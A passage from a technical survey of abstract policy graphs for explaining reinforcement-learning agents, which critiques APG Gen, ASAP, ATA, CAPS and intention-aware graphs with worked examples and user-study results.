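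Chance in the environment makes a coarse graph harder to read. Suppose ρ is 0.5, so that making item 3 uses up item 4 only half of the time. The values in the "make 4" group are now −2.5 and −1, item 3 has an importance of 0.75, and the group is again not divided at ε = 1. Two nodes now have a pair of outgoing edges with probability 0.5 each, and the pairs look identical on the graph even though their causes differ. After "make 3", the next action depends on whether item 4 happens to survive. After "make 4", it depends only on whether the agent holds item 3, but the group combines states with and without that item.

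Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap in value between the best action and the second-best, which is 1 in PrereqWorld. They argue that changing any one feature should then change the expected value by no more than ε. But √(p₀p₁) is never more than 1/2, so the importance is at most half the difference in value. In the workshop, item 3 changes the value by 2 but still causes no split at ε = 1.

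The importance measure gives less weight to rare features. If a feature is present in 1% of a group's transitions, √(p₀p₁) is about 0.0995. Even if the feature lowers the value by 10, its importance is only 0.995, so the algorithm does not split the group at ε = 1. The graph can therefore omit rare situations in which things go much worse than usual, which a supervisor would particularly want to see.

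### What a node's description covers

The algorithm records the feature that caused each split, so every node has a list of features and their values. A recorded state belongs to a node if and only if the agent takes the node's action there and the state matches the list. The listed features are the relevant ones for a state in that node, because changing one of them would move the state to another node, while changing any other feature would not unless the action also changed.

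Topin and Veloso give an example from an instance with eight items. One node covers all the states in which the agent holds items 2 and 3, and its action is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the prerequisites of item 1, so an operator who knows the recipe can confirm that the agent behaves as it should.

The recorded splits are less informative in the four-item workshop. The "make 1" group is never split, so its list is empty and its only membership rule is that the agent makes item 1. This doesn't explain when the agent makes item 1. It does so when it holds items 3 and 4, which can be found by looking for features that have the same value throughout the group. The description in the eight-item example seems to come from a check of this kind.

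### The tests

Topin and Veloso generated 100 random instances of PrereqWorld for each point on their plots. In the two prediction tests, they evaluated each instance 1,000 times.

One of these tests checked the feature lists by having the program classify each feature of a state as important or not. The instances had 15 items, and so 32,768 states, and the program received transitions from only some of the non-terminal ones. With transitions from 10% of the states, it was right more than 93% of the time. With 80%, it was right 98.7% of the time, whether or not the environment involved chance. The paper attributes the remaining errors to the greedy order of splitting. These figures are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many features were truly important. If only 3 of the 15 were important in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would score 80%.

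The other test measured how well the graph predicts the agent's action several steps ahead, given transitions from half of the non-terminal states. In deterministic instances, the predictions were consistently correct. It is unclear how this fits with the four-item workshop, where the printed algorithm leaves the second action undecided at ε = 1. Such cases may be rare in larger instances, or the code may treat ties differently. In stochastic instances, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps but did not collapse. Topin and Veloso conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable here and attribute the decline to averaging the transition probabilities within each node.

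They also measured the size of the graphs for environments with 5 to 30 items, or 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, even though each extra item doubles the number of states. They take this to mean that the size of a graph depends more on how many actions the task requires than on the number of states.

This is plausible, but the tests favoured small graphs. Topin and Veloso generated only instances that take about two actions per item, so a task with a billion states was only about 60 actions long. An environment with a billion states that all require different handling would not reduce to a small graph. The data also grew much faster than the graph, reaching about 268 million transitions for half of the non-terminal states in the largest instances.

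The policies and values came from value iteration, an algorithm that uses the known rules of the environment and updates every state's value until the values stop changing. The values were therefore essentially exact. The paper's stated motivation is deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the values and makes errors. If the errors vary with an irrelevant feature, APG Gen will split states on that feature, and if they hide a real difference, it will miss a split. The tests don't show how often this happens. They also don't show that people can use the graphs, since a user study was still under way when the paper appeared.

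### Equal values and different behaviour

Using the value function as a substitute for interchangeability assumes that states with the same action and value also have the same future. This can fail. For example, a delivery robot stands in a passage that ends in a junction, with one room to the left and one to the right. A binary feature records which room its parcel is for. The robot moves forward, then turns towards the correct room and collects a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9, the value at the start is 0.9 for either parcel, although the robot later turns in different directions.

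Both states have the same action and the same value, so the importance of the parcel's destination is exactly 0. APG Gen will not split them at any ε, so lowering the threshold, which fixed the workshop example, does not help here. The graph shows the robot moving forward and then turning left or right with probability 0.5 each, although the destination determines which way it turns. The node's description is also misleading, because it does not list the destination, and Topin and Veloso say that the agent is "oblivious" to unlisted features.

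States with different values may also have the same future behaviour. If a second feature recorded whether the reward was 1 or 10, the robot might drive the same way in both cases, but the values would differ greatly. APG Gen would then split the group and list the size of the reward as relevant, even though it has no effect on what the robot does.

Looking at features one at a time causes a further problem. Suppose a door is open when two switches are in the same position and closed otherwise, and the agent's value is −1 with the door open and −3 with it closed. If all four combinations are equally common, the average value is −2 for either position of either switch. Both switches therefore have importance 0, and the group is not split, even though it contains two quite different situations. This example contradicts Topin and Veloso's argument that states belong together if no single feature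 is important.

*StructRL* (2026), which uses graphs to help agents learn rather than to explain them, treats this kind of merging as a basic way for a graph to fail. It reports that in PointMaze, one of its test environments, states with different successors shared an abstract state. It distinguishes this problem from a lack of data, where a needed transition has never come up. An APG built from a small sample can also lack data, so a missing edge shows only that the move is not in the sample, and the agent may still make it.

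Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, tested how well an agent performs when its actions depend only on the value of its state. They grouped the states of trained agents by value with K-means, assigned each group the action that the policy favoured most within it, and used these actions in place of the policy's. In Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the policy always reached the maximum score of 500, but the groups' actions scored 9. This is probably because a pole leaning slightly left has the same value as one leaning slightly right, but needs the opposite push.

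This shows that value is a poor predictor of the current action, which makes it harder to trust as a predictor of later ones. It doesn't test APG Gen, which separates states by action before comparing their values and so would never put those two poles in one group.

### Grouping by what the policy pays attention to

Bekkemoen and Langseth also object to grouping by value because people have no intuitive sense of state values, so they can't easily understand why two similar-looking states are in different groups. They also think it is circular to group states by action and then use the groups to explain the action. Their own method, attention-based state space abstraction for policy summarization (ASAP), groups states by the features the policy's decisions depend on. It accepts continuous features, such as speed, but the policy must be differentiable and give a probability for each action.

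The method keeps the policy fixed and trains two small functions alongside it. One is a neural network that takes a state s and gives the probability u that it belongs to each of k groups. The other turns u into an attention map g, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. ASAP then uses the map to build a masked state:

ŝ = g · s + (1 − g) · s_baseline

The baseline is normally the state in which the task starts. A feature keeps its true value if its attention is 1 and takes its baseline value if its attention is 0. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, the baseline is a position of −0.5 and a speed of 0. If the car is at −0.3 with a speed of 0.04, and the attention is 0 for position and 1 for speed, the masked state has a position of −0.5 and a speed of 0.04. If the policy would choose the same action in the masked state as in the real one, it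 did not need the true position to choose that action.

Training minimises the sum of three terms over the recorded states:

‖π(· | s) − π(· | ŝ)‖² + λ₁ KL(p ‖ u) + λ₂ ‖g‖₁

The first term penalises masking that changes the policy's action probabilities, and the last favours maps that use few features. The middle term pushes each state firmly into one group by comparing u with a sharpened version, p. p is calculated by squaring each probability in u, dividing it by the group's total membership, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two equally large groups, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06. Dividing by membership discourages the network from putting every state in one large group. States that belong firmly to the same group have nearly the same attention map, so the map can describe the group.

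In Mountain Car, Bekkemoen and Langseth find one group in which the policy accelerates left based on speed alone, and another in which it does the same but speed matters less. A third group has no attention on either feature, which means that the policy acts there as it would at the start, not that it ignores its surroundings. The start is the baseline, and a different baseline would change the map.

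Their graph for Flappy Bird, in which a bird flaps to pass through gaps between pipes, has 11 groups. Early on, before any pipe is near, the policy relies mostly on the bird's height, speed and rotation. In one of the two groups where the bird usually flaps, the policy relies mainly on the first pipe, especially the lower edge of the gap. In the other, the bird is about to climb to a higher second gap, and the policy seems to use the first pipe to judge where the bird is. They had not expected this, and an APG could not have shown it.

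To test whether the groups match the policy, they again gave each group one action and played episodes using those actions. The table shows the average score over 100 episodes. For comparison, it includes the groups based on value and K-means groups based on the activations of the policy network's second-to-last layer, which are similar to the information used for the Atari maps.

| Environment | Original policy | ASAP groups | Activation groups | Value groups |
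|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 201 | 9 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −96 | −89 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 338 | 310 | 14 |

In Mountain Car and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the score is minus the number of steps taken. A score of −200 in Mountain Car or −500 in Acrobot means that the groups never completed the task. ASAP is the only method in the table that works in every environment. Its success in Flappy Bird is impressive because a flap at the wrong moment can end the game.

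The score measures how well the groups perform, though, not how closely they follow the policy. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming body, the ASAP groups outscored the policy they were meant to imitate, so they must have acted differently and left out some of its mistakes. The activation groups came closest to the original policy's score in Mountain Car, Acrobot and Swimmer.

Bekkemoen and Langseth also checked whether states in the same group resemble each other, using the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. Among the methods that used information from the policy, ASAP ranked first or second in every environment, but its scores were only between 0.06 and 0.23, so the groups overlap considerably. In Flappy Bird, the two flapping groups are spread across several others.

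ASAP controls the level of detail through the number of groups, k, which is less convenient than ε. The researchers chose k by running the method several times and inspecting the results, and they leave finding a better way to future work. Each value of k also requires training from scratch, so the groups at a finer level will not generally be subdivisions of the coarser ones. The experiments used at most a dozen or so named features, and the researchers did not test the graphs on users. They consider the current presentation unsuitable for non-experts.

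### Training the agent to suit its graph

APG Gen and ASAP explain an agent without changing it, whereas *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025), by Shi Peng, Si Liu and colleagues, changes the agent so that a graph will fit it better. The method trains the agent on abstract states, then groups those states into larger clusters for an abstract policy graph, ensuring that all the states in a cluster have the same action. Peng and colleagues had noticed that graphs with larger clusters tend to have higher fidelity, and they train on abstract states to make the clusters larger.

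The earlier paper *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how such training can work and what drawbacks it can have. Jin and colleagues trained agents on abstract states so that they could prove facts about the agents' safety. Min Zhang worked on both papers, although the later method may differ in its details. The 2021 method divides the range of each feature into intervals, so the state space becomes a grid of boxes. In the paper's Mountain Car example, a car at position 0.19 with speed 0.01 falls into the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. The network receives only the edges of the box, so it must choose the same action for every state inside.

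An agent like this can't tell apart two states in the same box. If the best action changes at position 0.15, the agent will be wrong on one side. Jin and colleagues measured how much this matters by training agents with fine, intermediate and coarse boxes. In Pendulum, which involves swinging a rod upright, agents with coarse boxes did about as well as those with fine ones. In Mountain Car and Cart Pole, agents with finer boxes earned more reward. Cart Pole agents trained with intervals of 0.01 for all four features fell well short of an ordinary agent. Narrowing the interval to 0.001 for the pole's angle alone brought their performance close to the ordinary agent's. The loss can therefore be small with suitable boxes, but someone has to find them, and the researchers did so by comparing against an ordinary agent.

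Peng and colleagues report that their graphs have up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, and that people who used them predicted the agent's behaviour 35.7% more accurately on average. They describe the rewards as "competitive", so there may be some loss of reward.

The larger problem is that the graph explains a different agent. Suppose a warehouse owner wants to know why a robot already in use sometimes drops parcels. Retraining the robot on abstract states gives it a new policy, which may not make that mistake. The new graph will describe the new policy faithfully, but it won't help the owner find out what was wrong with the old one. If the owner switches to the new policy, the graph becomes relevant, but somebody has to repeat any safety tests done on the old policy. The method therefore suits people who can still choose what to train, but is of little help to people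 investigating an agent that somebody else has trained.

The gain in fidelity is also greater for the agent's action than for its route, a distinction that already mattered in the corridor. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the car accelerates to the right from anywhere in the box described above. They suppose that it can then be at any position from 0.11 to 0.39, with a speed from 0.015 to 0.025. This range overlaps four boxes, so the graph needs four edges even though the agent takes the same action throughout the first box. Any particular car follows only one of those edges.

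## Policy graphs whose level of detail the user can change

The threshold ε of an abstract policy graph does not directly control the number of nodes, and ASAP needs retraining for each number of groups. *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds all its levels at once, so the user can move between them. It also labels every node in English, because it is meant partly for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) adds "what if" questions and a second user study. Both papers use only small simulated tasks, such as Mountain Car, Blackjack and a grid with a cliff.

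CAPS needs fewer than 500 recorded steps from the trained agent. For each step, it stores the state, the action, the next state, the value of the state and a measure of the policy's uncertainty. In Mountain Car, where a good run takes a little over 100 steps, this is about four runs. A sample this small is convenient but can miss rare events. If the agent makes a particular move from a node 2% of the time, and the recording includes 50 steps from that node, there is a 36% chance that the move will be missing from the graph.

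### A tree that separates real states from artificial ones

CAPS forms its groups with CLTree, a 2004 clustering algorithm based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts points by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 0.02. It normally learns these questions from labelled points, but recorded states have no labels. *FIND IT*, a paper on a different clustering method, explains that CLTree therefore gives all the real points one label and scatters artificial points with another label evenly over the same region. CLTree then finds the cut that best separates the two kinds of point, and repeats this within each part.

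Suppose an agent on a one-metre track has ten recorded positions in the first 20 cm and ten in the last 20 cm. CLTree adds twenty artificial points, four at each end and twelve in the middle. A cut at 20 cm separates ten real and four artificial points from the rest. A second cut at 80 cm isolates the middle, which has no real points. The two ends remain as groups, and the user didn't have to set the number of groups in advance.

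In CAPS, each point includes the agent's action and the state's value as well as its features. McCalmon and colleagues added the action and value because states with similar features don't always lead to similar behaviour.

Every cut divides one group into two, so the levels are nested. Four rounds of cuts give at most 16 groups and five rounds at most 32, and the user chooses which level of the tree to view. Going down one level adds detail throughout the graph. A supervisor who wanted a closer look at a single node would need software that expanded only that node. Nesting makes this possible, but the papers only present whole graphs at a single level.

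CLTree splits states at gaps in the data, whereas APG Gen splits them by differences in value. CLTree should therefore help with the delivery robot whose two parcels have the same value but different destinations. The destination feature is either 0 or 1, so there is a gap between the values where CLTree can split. For the same reason, CLTree can also split on a feature that has no effect on what the agent does.

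CAPS draws edges by counting transitions with Topin and Veloso's algorithm, but it labels them with actions and their probabilities, since an agent with a stochastic policy may take several actions in one node. McCalmon and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each environment. CAPS's fidelity was at least as high as that of the graphs of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues in every environment except one small grid, where Topin and Veloso's method could nearly memorise the right action for every state.

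### How CAPS picks a default level

Users who know nothing about trees can't be expected to choose a height, so CAPS suggests one. It picks the height with the lowest score:

score = ζ + (average of H(c) over the groups) + α × (number of groups)

The last term penalises large graphs, and α sets how strongly. H(c) is the entropy of the agent's actions in group c. It is 0 if the agent takes the same action in every state of the group, and 1 bit if the states are evenly split between two actions. A low average entropy means a reader can tell from the node what the agent will do.

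The value error ζ is meant to show how well the graph's transitions match the real ones. For each group, it compares the average value of the states, V(c), with an estimate calculated from the graph:

V_est(c) = γ Σ P(c, c′) V(c′)

ζ is the average of (V(c) − V_est(c))² over the groups. But both papers leave the immediate reward, which is part of a state's value, out of this formula. As a result, a perfect graph doesn't get a perfect score. The corridor with four cells shows how much this can matter. With γ at 0.9 as before, the cells have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

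| Groups | ζ as printed | ζ with the reward included |
|---|---|---|
| Four single cells | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two halves | 0.137 | 0.0003 |
| The whole corridor | 0.078 | 0.0009 |

When the formula includes the reward, the exact graph has no error and the coarsest graph has the most. The printed formula omits the reward, which reverses this order. Almost all of the error it computes is the missing reward, and merging cells spreads that reward more thinly. If the code follows the printed formula, the default level may be too coarse in tasks where the reward comes only at the end.

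The mistake may be only in the published formula, since McCalmon and colleagues' plot shows ζ falling as the graphs grow, as it should. In Mountain Car, where every step has a reward of −1, omitting the term shifts every group's error by the same amount, so it should distort the choice less.

Even with the correct formula, the score would have another weakness, because its terms have different units. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which actions are best, but it multiplies ζ by 100 and doesn't change the other two terms. The default level could therefore change even though the agent behaves the same way.

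### From groups to sentences

The labels come from predicates, simple statements that are either true or false in a given state. For Mountain Car, five predicates describe the car's position, from "high up on the left slope" to "high up on the right slope", and five describe its motion, such as "moving left slowly". The user supplies the predicates and sorts them into sets in which no two can be true at once.

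CAPS checks every predicate in every recorded state. It adds a predicate to a node's label if the predicate holds in more than a certain share of the node's states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they come from different sets and are strongly correlated within the node. Otherwise, it joins them with "or".

An earlier labelling method by Hayes and Shah (2017) kept only predicates that held in every state, so a single exception could remove a predicate. For one node in Cart Pole, it produced no label, while CAPS described the pole as standing up and the cart as moving either left or right and positioned on the left or in the middle. The CAPS label is more useful than no label, but "moving either left or right" rules out only a stationary cart.

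The correlation rule can also make labels vaguer than they need to be. If "at the bottom" and "moving slowly" each hold independently in 95% of a node's states, both hold in about 90% of them, but their correlation is 0, so CAPS joins them with "or". If a predicate holds in all of a node's states, its correlation with any other predicate is undefined because it doesn't vary, although "and" would be safe there.

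CAPS adds the labels after forming the groups. Poor predicates therefore can't reduce the graph's fidelity, but the labels also don't explain the grouping. For example, the tree may have split two nodes on a speed for which the user has no predicate, and the nodes would then have the same label. In an abstract policy graph, by contrast, a node's description comes from the splits that created it.

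Users must also program the predicates for each new environment, along with a function that runs the agent, according to the instructions that McCalmon, Le and colleagues published with the code for CAPS. Someone without technical training can use the finished graph but will need help making one. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes techniques for defining, extending and refining predicates, and uses a language model to interpret users' questions about the policy.

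### The Mountain Car graph

The car's engine is too weak to reach the flag on the right-hand hill by accelerating right the whole way, which is what most people would expect the car to do. In the CAPS graph, the car starts in the node "at the bottom and moving right slowly", where the agent sometimes accelerates left, sometimes right and sometimes not at all. This builds up momentum until the car is high on the left slope. There the agent stops accelerating, and the car rolls down through the valley, rises quickly up the right slope and reaches the goal.

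A reader can follow this route by taking the most probable edge out of each node. The node "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly" has a single action, no acceleration, with a probability of 100%. It also shows that the agent has 47 steps left on average and a 0% chance of failing.

The mixed actions at the bottom are harder to interpret. McCalmon and colleagues attribute them to the policy's own randomness. This is possible because the agent was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which produces policies that involve chance. But the node also merges states with different speeds and positions, so the merging may cause the mixture, as in the Atari graphs. A finer level of the tree could help decide between these explanations. If the actions remained just as mixed after splitting the node by speed, randomness would become more likely.

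### Critical states and "what if" questions

CAPS outlines critical nodes in red. These are nodes where the agent's choice of action matters, which CAPS infers from the agent's certainty. For a stochastic policy, it averages the entropy of the action probabilities over the states in each node and marks the tenth of the nodes with the lowest averages. For a deterministic policy, it uses the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values instead.

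The cut-off is relative, so even a graph of a completely safe task will have some nodes marked as critical. Certainty is also an unreliable sign of importance. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent at a traffic light that earns a reward for driving up on green and a penalty for driving up on red, while its action on yellow doesn't matter. The agent always drives up on green, always turns left on yellow, and on red chooses at random between the three moves that avoid the penalty. It never makes a mistake, yet its entropy is highest on red, where one action would be penalized, and 0 on yellow. A rule based on low entropy would therefore mark yellow as critical and miss red.

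They use the same example to argue against choosing between graphs by entropy. A graph that separates green from the other two lights can reproduce the best policy, while one that separates red from the other two can't. But when they weighted entropy by how often each light appears, the better graph had the higher entropy, and so the worse score (0.89 against 0.71), because green is rare. CAPS avoids this problem by giving every group equal weight in its score, which gives the better graph an average entropy of about 0.6 bits and the other about 1.0.

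Liu and colleagues use the critical nodes for "what if" questions. They force the agent to take a different action there, let its policy continue from the resulting state, and report two measures:

- the number of steps that the agent then takes to finish the task
- the failure probability, which is the chance that it fails within a set number of steps

The failure probability comes from a small neural network trained on about 100,000 samples of the agent's behaviour, at least 200 times as much data as the graph needs. If the agent rarely fails in those samples, the network has few examples of failure to learn from, and a forced action may lead to the kind of state that is rare in its training data.

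Both measures are averages over a node, so "47 steps" could come from a mixture of states that are 30 and 64 steps from the goal. The forced action also lasts only one step. In Mountain Car, one wrong push out of a hundred may do little harm, because the policy can recover. That result would show that the agent can handle a single mistake, but not what would happen if it made the same choice every time.

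### Can people read the graphs?

McCalmon and colleagues ran their first user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed each worker one of three still frames from Mountain Car. Most workers also received a policy graph. They had to pick the node that matched the frame, were told which node was correct, and then had to predict the agent's next action. The 2022 paper reports 120 participants, but the rows of its table add up to 163, the number that Liu and colleagues report.

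| Graph shown | Participants | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstracts of both papers report 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best graph, but these figures match only the 20 slowest responses in each group, which the 2022 table lists separately. Over all responses, the result is 70% against 16%, which is still a large and statistically significant difference.

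The cause of this result is less clear. Only the CAPS graph had English labels, although the graph made with the method of Zahavy and colleagues had pictures. The 3% for Topin and Veloso's graph suggests that finding the right node among unlabelled circles is almost impossible. The study therefore can't show whether CAPS forms better groups or only describes them better. Since CAPS adds its labels after grouping, the researchers could have tested this by putting the same kind of label on all three graphs or removing the labels from their own.

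Labels mattered less for the question about the action, because by then everyone knew the right node. CAPS still did much better, so its graph was probably easier to read in other ways too, perhaps because of its size or the actions on its edges.

The participants without a graph did much worse than the 33% or so they would have scored by guessing among the three actions, presumably because they expected the car to accelerate towards the flag. The researchers had chosen Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive, so the study shows that a graph can correct a wrong expectation in three selected frames. The benefit could be much smaller in a task where people's first guess is usually right.

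McCalmon and colleagues also tested CAPS graphs of different sizes, which is the most direct evidence so far on whether the level of detail matters to readers. They plot the scores but don't state them in the text. They report that the default size offered the best combination of comprehension and low action entropy. People who found the right node named the right action at least 90% of the time. This suggests that graph size mainly affects how easily people find the right node, and that reading off the action is easy after that.

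This supports choosing the graph's size carefully, but it doesn't show that people benefit from having several levels. Everyone answered the same two questions about a single moment. The study didn't include a question about the agent's overall strategy, which might be easier to answer from a smaller graph. It also didn't test whether people pick a useful level when they control it themselves, although this control distinguishes CAPS from the other two methods.

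### Confidence before and after

For the second study, Liu and colleagues recruited students at Wake Forest University, about three quarters of whom knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 3 and studied a CAPS graph. They then said how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail, and what it would do in a certain state. After that, they could ask up to three "what if" questions before rating their confidence again.

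| Environment | Participants | Confidence rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 51 | 29.4% | 51.0% | 19.6% |
| Mountain Car | 44 | 47.7% | 34.1% | 18.2% |

The abstract states that confidence rose for 68.2% of users, which matches neither row of the table. That percentage equals 30 of the 44 Mountain Car participants, whereas the table shows a rise for 21. The other nine may have started at the top of the scale and stayed there, but the paper doesn't explain the percentage.

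Liu and colleagues conclude from the larger rise in confidence in Mountain Car that the tool is more effective in difficult environments. But many more participants in Gridworld started at 3, the highest rating, so their confidence could not rise. Among those who started lower, confidence rose for 15 of 20 in Gridworld and 21 of 28 in Mountain Car, which is 75% in both.

The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the "what if" answers from the confidence people often gain just by spending time on a task. The three factual questions don't help, because the students answered them before asking any "what if" questions. Apart from the number of steps, which only 61% got right in Gridworld, at least 94% answered each question correctly. Since the graph displays the answers, this is good evidence that students can read it, but weaker evidence that they understood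 the agent.

### Adding desires and intentions

A CAPS node describes the agent's situation, and its edges show what the agent does next, but neither gives the agent's purpose. If someone asks a cook why a pot of water is on the stove, "to make pasta" is a better answer than "because the pot was full and the stove was free". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add a layer to the policy graph to explain actions by their purpose. Their method needs only recordings of the agent's states and actions, not access to its network, value function or reward.

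The test environment is Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make onion soup together. An agent puts three onions in a pot, waits, fills a dish with soup and delivers it to a service counter. Here the predicates, such as "the agent is carrying a dish" and "the pot is ready", define the abstract states directly. Two situations count as the same state if the same predicates hold in both.

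On top of these states, a person lists desires that the agent might have. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d to take in them. The desire to serve soup, for example, covers the states in which the agent faces the service counter with soup in its hands, and the action is "interact". The intention I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in state s will eventually fulfil the desire. Outside S_d it is the average over the possible next states:

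I_d(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) I_d(s′)

Within S_d, the algorithm adds the probability of taking a_d immediately to the chance of fulfilling the desire later after doing something else. It starts from S_d and works backwards through the graph until the contributions become negligible.

Suppose an agent holding soup serves it with probability 0.8 when it faces the counter, and otherwise never serves it. Its intention to serve is then 0.8. If the agent is one step away and reaches the counter with probability 0.9, and otherwise never serves the soup, its intention is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The user sets a commitment threshold C and attributes an intention to the agent only where I_d is at least C. With C at 0.75, the agent is said to intend to serve only once it faces the counter. Lowering C to 0.5 also attributes the intention to it one step earlier. A lower threshold gives a reason for more of the agent's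 behaviour, but more of those intentions will go unfulfilled.

The graph can then answer questions of three kinds. In one recorded state, the agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot.

| Question | How the graph answers it | Answer in this state |
|---|---|---|
| What do you intend to do? | Lists the desires with I_d of at least C | Serve soup (0.82) |
| How will you do it? | Moves repeatedly to the next state with the highest I_d | Take the soup, go right, go down, serve |
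| Why this action? | Calculates how much the action is expected to raise I_d | Taking the soup very probably raises it, by about 0.01 |

"Why not another action?" is harder to answer. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest comparing the answers for both actions, but this fails if the agent hardly ever took the alternative. CAPS can force the action in a simulator, which isn't possible when a graph is built only from observations.

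They score the explanations on interpretability, the share of time in which the agent has at least one intention, and reliability, the average probability that it will fulfil that intention. Their graphs use 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each, far more data than CAPS. In the best case with C at 0.5, the agent had an intention 77% of the time and a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only 15% of the time, because they spent most of the game apparently idle.

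The layer also exposed problems that weren't visible in the score. In one kitchen, a pair of agents earned about 102 points, but one of them was never in a position to fulfil any of the listed desires, and its partner was doing all the work. In another game, an agent had no clear intention for about 80 steps, and a closer look showed that it was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate.

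Intentions describe where the agent is heading over many steps, without assuming that it has options. They aren't another nested level, because they don't divide the states into separate groups. The same state can belong to several intentions, as when an agent holding an onion might use either of two pots.

The predicates that define the states do provide levels of detail, because adding a predicate can only subdivide the existing states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compared four sets of predicates. The basic set describes the agent's own situation, a second adds what the partner is holding, a third instead adds where the partner is, and the largest adds both. They tested each set by having an agent choose actions according to the probabilities in the resulting graph. In the simplest kitchen, where the original pair of agents scored 251, using this agent as a replacement lowered the score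 by 61 points with the basic set and by 7 with the largest.

In a kitchen where the agents must pass things over a counter, which details the graph included mattered more than how many. The original pair scored 108. The replacement lost all of those points when the graph left out the partner's position, even if it included what the partner was holding. It did at least as well as the original when the graph included the position.

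The intention measures barely differed between the four graphs in that kitchen. Two of the graphs described behaviour that scores nothing, but this didn't show in their reliability. This can happen because reliability is calculated from the graph's own probabilities, not by counting fulfilled intentions in new games. If the graph merges states that lead to different futures, as with the delivery robot's two parcels, its intentions will be wrong too.

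A high probability also doesn't show whether a behavior is a goal or a side effect. If a robot always beeps at a certain door on its way to the charger, and someone lists beeping there as a desire, the robot will count as having a strong intention to do it. As with the Pacman agent's bonus bricks, recordings of the usual route aren't enough to tell whether the door matters.

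## Summarising how behaviour changes during training

The graphs described so far each explain one finished policy, but an agent's policy changes throughout training. Someone overseeing the training may want to know what the agent has started doing, what it has stopped doing, and when. Separate graphs for each stage would be hard to compare, because methods such as APG Gen and CAPS would group states differently each time and the nodes would not match. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, use one set of abstract states for the whole of training, chosen to make the changes stand out. Their method also divides training into a few periods of fairly constant behaviour. They tested it on two small simulated tasks, a maze and a lunar landing.

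### Explaining by contrast

When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else. *BXRL* (2026) gives the example of a barn that caught fire. "Because it had oxygen in it" is correct but useless, since nearby buildings also contained oxygen and did not burn. A useful answer is a cause present in one case and absent in the other.

Bewley and colleagues apply this idea to abstraction. A shared description of several policies should keep whatever differs between them and can drop the rest. The similarly named method in *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024) has a different goal, which is to help an agent learn. It groups states that occur close together in time and does not compare policies.

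### Measuring how far policies differ

The method needs only recorded transitions, each labelled with the policy that produced it, and doesn't use the agent's network, actions or rewards. Once the state space is divided into m abstract states, J_i(x, x′) is the share of policy i's transitions that start in abstract state x and end in abstract state x′. These shares add up to 1 over all pairs (x, x′) and form the joint distribution of policy i.

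An edge in a policy graph shows only the chance that an agent in x will go to x′. The joint distribution also shows how often the agent is in x. This is worth including because the states an agent visits are part of its behaviour. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares separately trained copies of an agent, notes that in tasks such as walking, different gaits and ways of recovering balance take the agent to different states.

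If each policy has a weight ρ_i, and the weights add up to 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the policies is

JSD = H(Σᵢ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σᵢ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

where H(J) = −Σ J log J is the entropy of the transitions. The first term is the entropy of all the policies' transitions pooled together, and the second is the average entropy within each policy. If the policies behave identically, pooling them adds no unpredictability, and the divergence is 0.

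Bewley and colleagues derive this measure from a guessing game. Someone picks a policy at random according to the weights, draws one of its transitions, and asks which policy it came from. The divergence is how much information the transition gives about the policy's identity.

Suppose two equally weighted policies operate in the same room. One always stays in the left half and the other in the right. If the whole room is one abstract state, both policies have a single possible transition, from the room to itself. All entropies and the divergence are therefore 0, and the player can only guess at random. Splitting this state down the middle gives the first policy only left-to-left transitions and the second only right-to-right ones. Each policy's own entropy is still 0. The pool now contains two equally common transitions, so its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and the player can always name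 the right policy.

This is the highest possible value for two equally weighted policies. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) uses the same measure to compare an agent's choices with and without a stored memory, and gives the maximum as one bit, which is log 2 in other units. It also notes that the measure doesn't show which set of choices is better.

Most policies overlap more than this. The next table shows the case where each policy starts some of its runs on the other policy's side and stays there until the run ends.

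| Share of steps on its own side | Divergence after the split | Worth a penalty of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No |
| 65% | 0.046 | No |
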